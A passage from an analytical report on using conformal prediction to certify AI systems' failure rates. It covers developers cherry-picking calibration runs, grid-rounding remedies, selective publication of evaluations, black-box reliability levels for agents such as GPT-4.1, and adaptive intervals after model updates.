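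The filter could also discard an honest developer whose chatbot has weak safeguards, because that developer's scores may be unusual. Removing those scores would hide the failures that an insurer most needs to know about. The observed coverage is an average over all participants, so it does not rule this out.

Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, add protection for the training stage, where a participant can corrupt the shared predictor. Participants exchange only some of the model's parameters in each round, which reduces the expected strength of random interference. Developers who each fit their own predictor and release only intervals have no shared predictor to corrupt. Kang and colleagues use "coverage attack" for the attack that lowers coverage, while Lari and colleagues use it for the one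 that widens intervals.

### Recalibrating until the result looks good

A developer can mislead the combiner without inventing any data, by calibrating several times on different samples and releasing the narrowest interval. Selecting an interval this way makes it invalid, even though each candidate is valid on its own.

*Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) measured how much coverage is lost by calibrating 20 times and keeping the result with the lowest coverage. Over 300 trials at a nominal 90%, coverage averaged 89.2% with this selection and 90.0% without it. The loss is small because the calibration sets were large, and it matches what the paper's formula gives for about 5,000 items. For a developer with 50 items and a 95% interval, the lowest of 20 independent calibrations typically covers only about 90% of new prompts, while a calibration without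 this selection covers 96.1% on average.

Their remedy is to round every cutoff up to the next point on a grid. A public random number fixes the position of the grid before anyone sees the data. If the grid points are 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on, cutoffs of 17.3, 19.5 and 21.8 all become 22, so the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. Rounding up can only widen the interval, so the 1−α guarantee still holds.

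The grid spacing controls the probability ρ that two honest calibrations end at different points. If a developer calibrates M times, the chance that it has more than one result to choose from is at most (M−1)ρ. For M = 20 and ρ = 0.01, this bound is 19%. In the experiment, the developer had more than one result to choose from in 1.3% of trials.

Requiring replicability can make prediction sets much larger. In a simulated image task with 25,000 calibration items, ρ = 0.1 increased the average set from 15 labels to 18, and ρ = 0.01 increased it to 56. In another task with 800 items, ρ = 0.1 more than tripled the size of the sets. In a test across four hospitals with roughly 120 to 200 patients each, most sets contained both possible diagnoses even at ρ of 0.3 to 0.5. The method also works for calibration sets of unequal size, but the smaller set largely determines how coarse the grid must be.

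A regulator could use the method to audit a developer by collecting its own sample from the same population, calibrating the same predictor on the same grid and checking that the cutoff matches. A mismatch would be suspicious but would not prove cheating, because honest calibrations also disagree with probability up to ρ. The method does not stop a developer from leaving out embarrassing prompts or trying several predictors. To prevent that, the developer would have to commit to its data, predictor and scoring rule in advance, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each.

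Publication can be selective too. OpenAI requires outside testers to sign non-disclosure agreements and get its approval before publishing. It says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and payment never depends on the result. But outsiders cannot see which results remain unpublished. If five testers each calculated an independent 95% upper limit for the same failure rate and only the lowest was published, it would fall below the true rate up to 22.6% of the time.

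### Conformal prediction for AI agents

Some evaluators already use conformal prediction on individual AI systems. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, asks a model the same question ten times, ranks its answers by how often they appear, and uses the rank of the correct answer as the nonconformity score. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so an outsider could use it through an ordinary interface.

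The main output is a "reliability level", the number of calibration questions on which the most common answer is correct, divided by the total number of calibration questions plus one. GPT-4.1 gets 94.6% on grade-school mathematics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano gets 66.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Mouzouni calls the level a lower bound on the accuracy of the most common answer, but this is true only on average over calibration sets. With 500 questions, a level of 94.6% is 474 correct answers divided by 501. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, the level would be too high in nearly half of all calibration sets. An exact binomial calculation for the same result gives a 95% lower confidence limit of about 93%, which an insurer should use instead.

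The prediction sets also fell short of their 90% target on three of the five benchmarks for GPT-4.1:

| Benchmark | Calibration items | Observed coverage | Questions never answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 82 | 70.7% | 26.8% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 125 | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 500 | 83.8% | 15.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 500 | 95.6% | 2.4% |
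| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 408 | 97.6% | 0.5% |

A set built from the model's own answers cannot contain the right answer if the model never gives it. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to the model's limits rather than the calibration. But the 1−α guarantee covers all questions, including those the model cannot answer. If such questions had an infinite score and made up more than 10% of the calibration set, the standard method would return every possible answer. The experiment used sets of at most two answers, so the guarantee did not apply to them. It also used single questions about ability, not multi-step tasks or tests of safety.

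Gao and colleagues' forecasts of agent quality show what can happen after a model update. Their 80% intervals had about the right coverage on average, but coverage was only 64.6% for the 15 agents on which online sources disagreed most. Calibrating the intervals for those agents separately raised their coverage to 80.4% and made them 22% wider.

To handle new releases, they used adaptive conformal inference, which changes the miscoverage level after each outcome:

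new level = old level + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.04, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.01. The level is therefore stable when one interval in five misses. After one agent's release, the intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over two days.

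This controls the long-run share of misses but not the probability of a miss just after an update. It also needs quick feedback on every outcome, which is easy to get for a public score that updates hourly but slow and costly if people have to grade harmful answers.

The paper's coverage figures do not quite agree. If the 35 stable agents had coverage of about 80% and the other 15 had 64.6%, the average would be about 75%, but the paper reports 80.4%. It also counts five agents with coverage below 75% in one place and at least 11 in another. The forecasts are for a composite quality score, so even accurate coverage would not show that the method works for harm scores.
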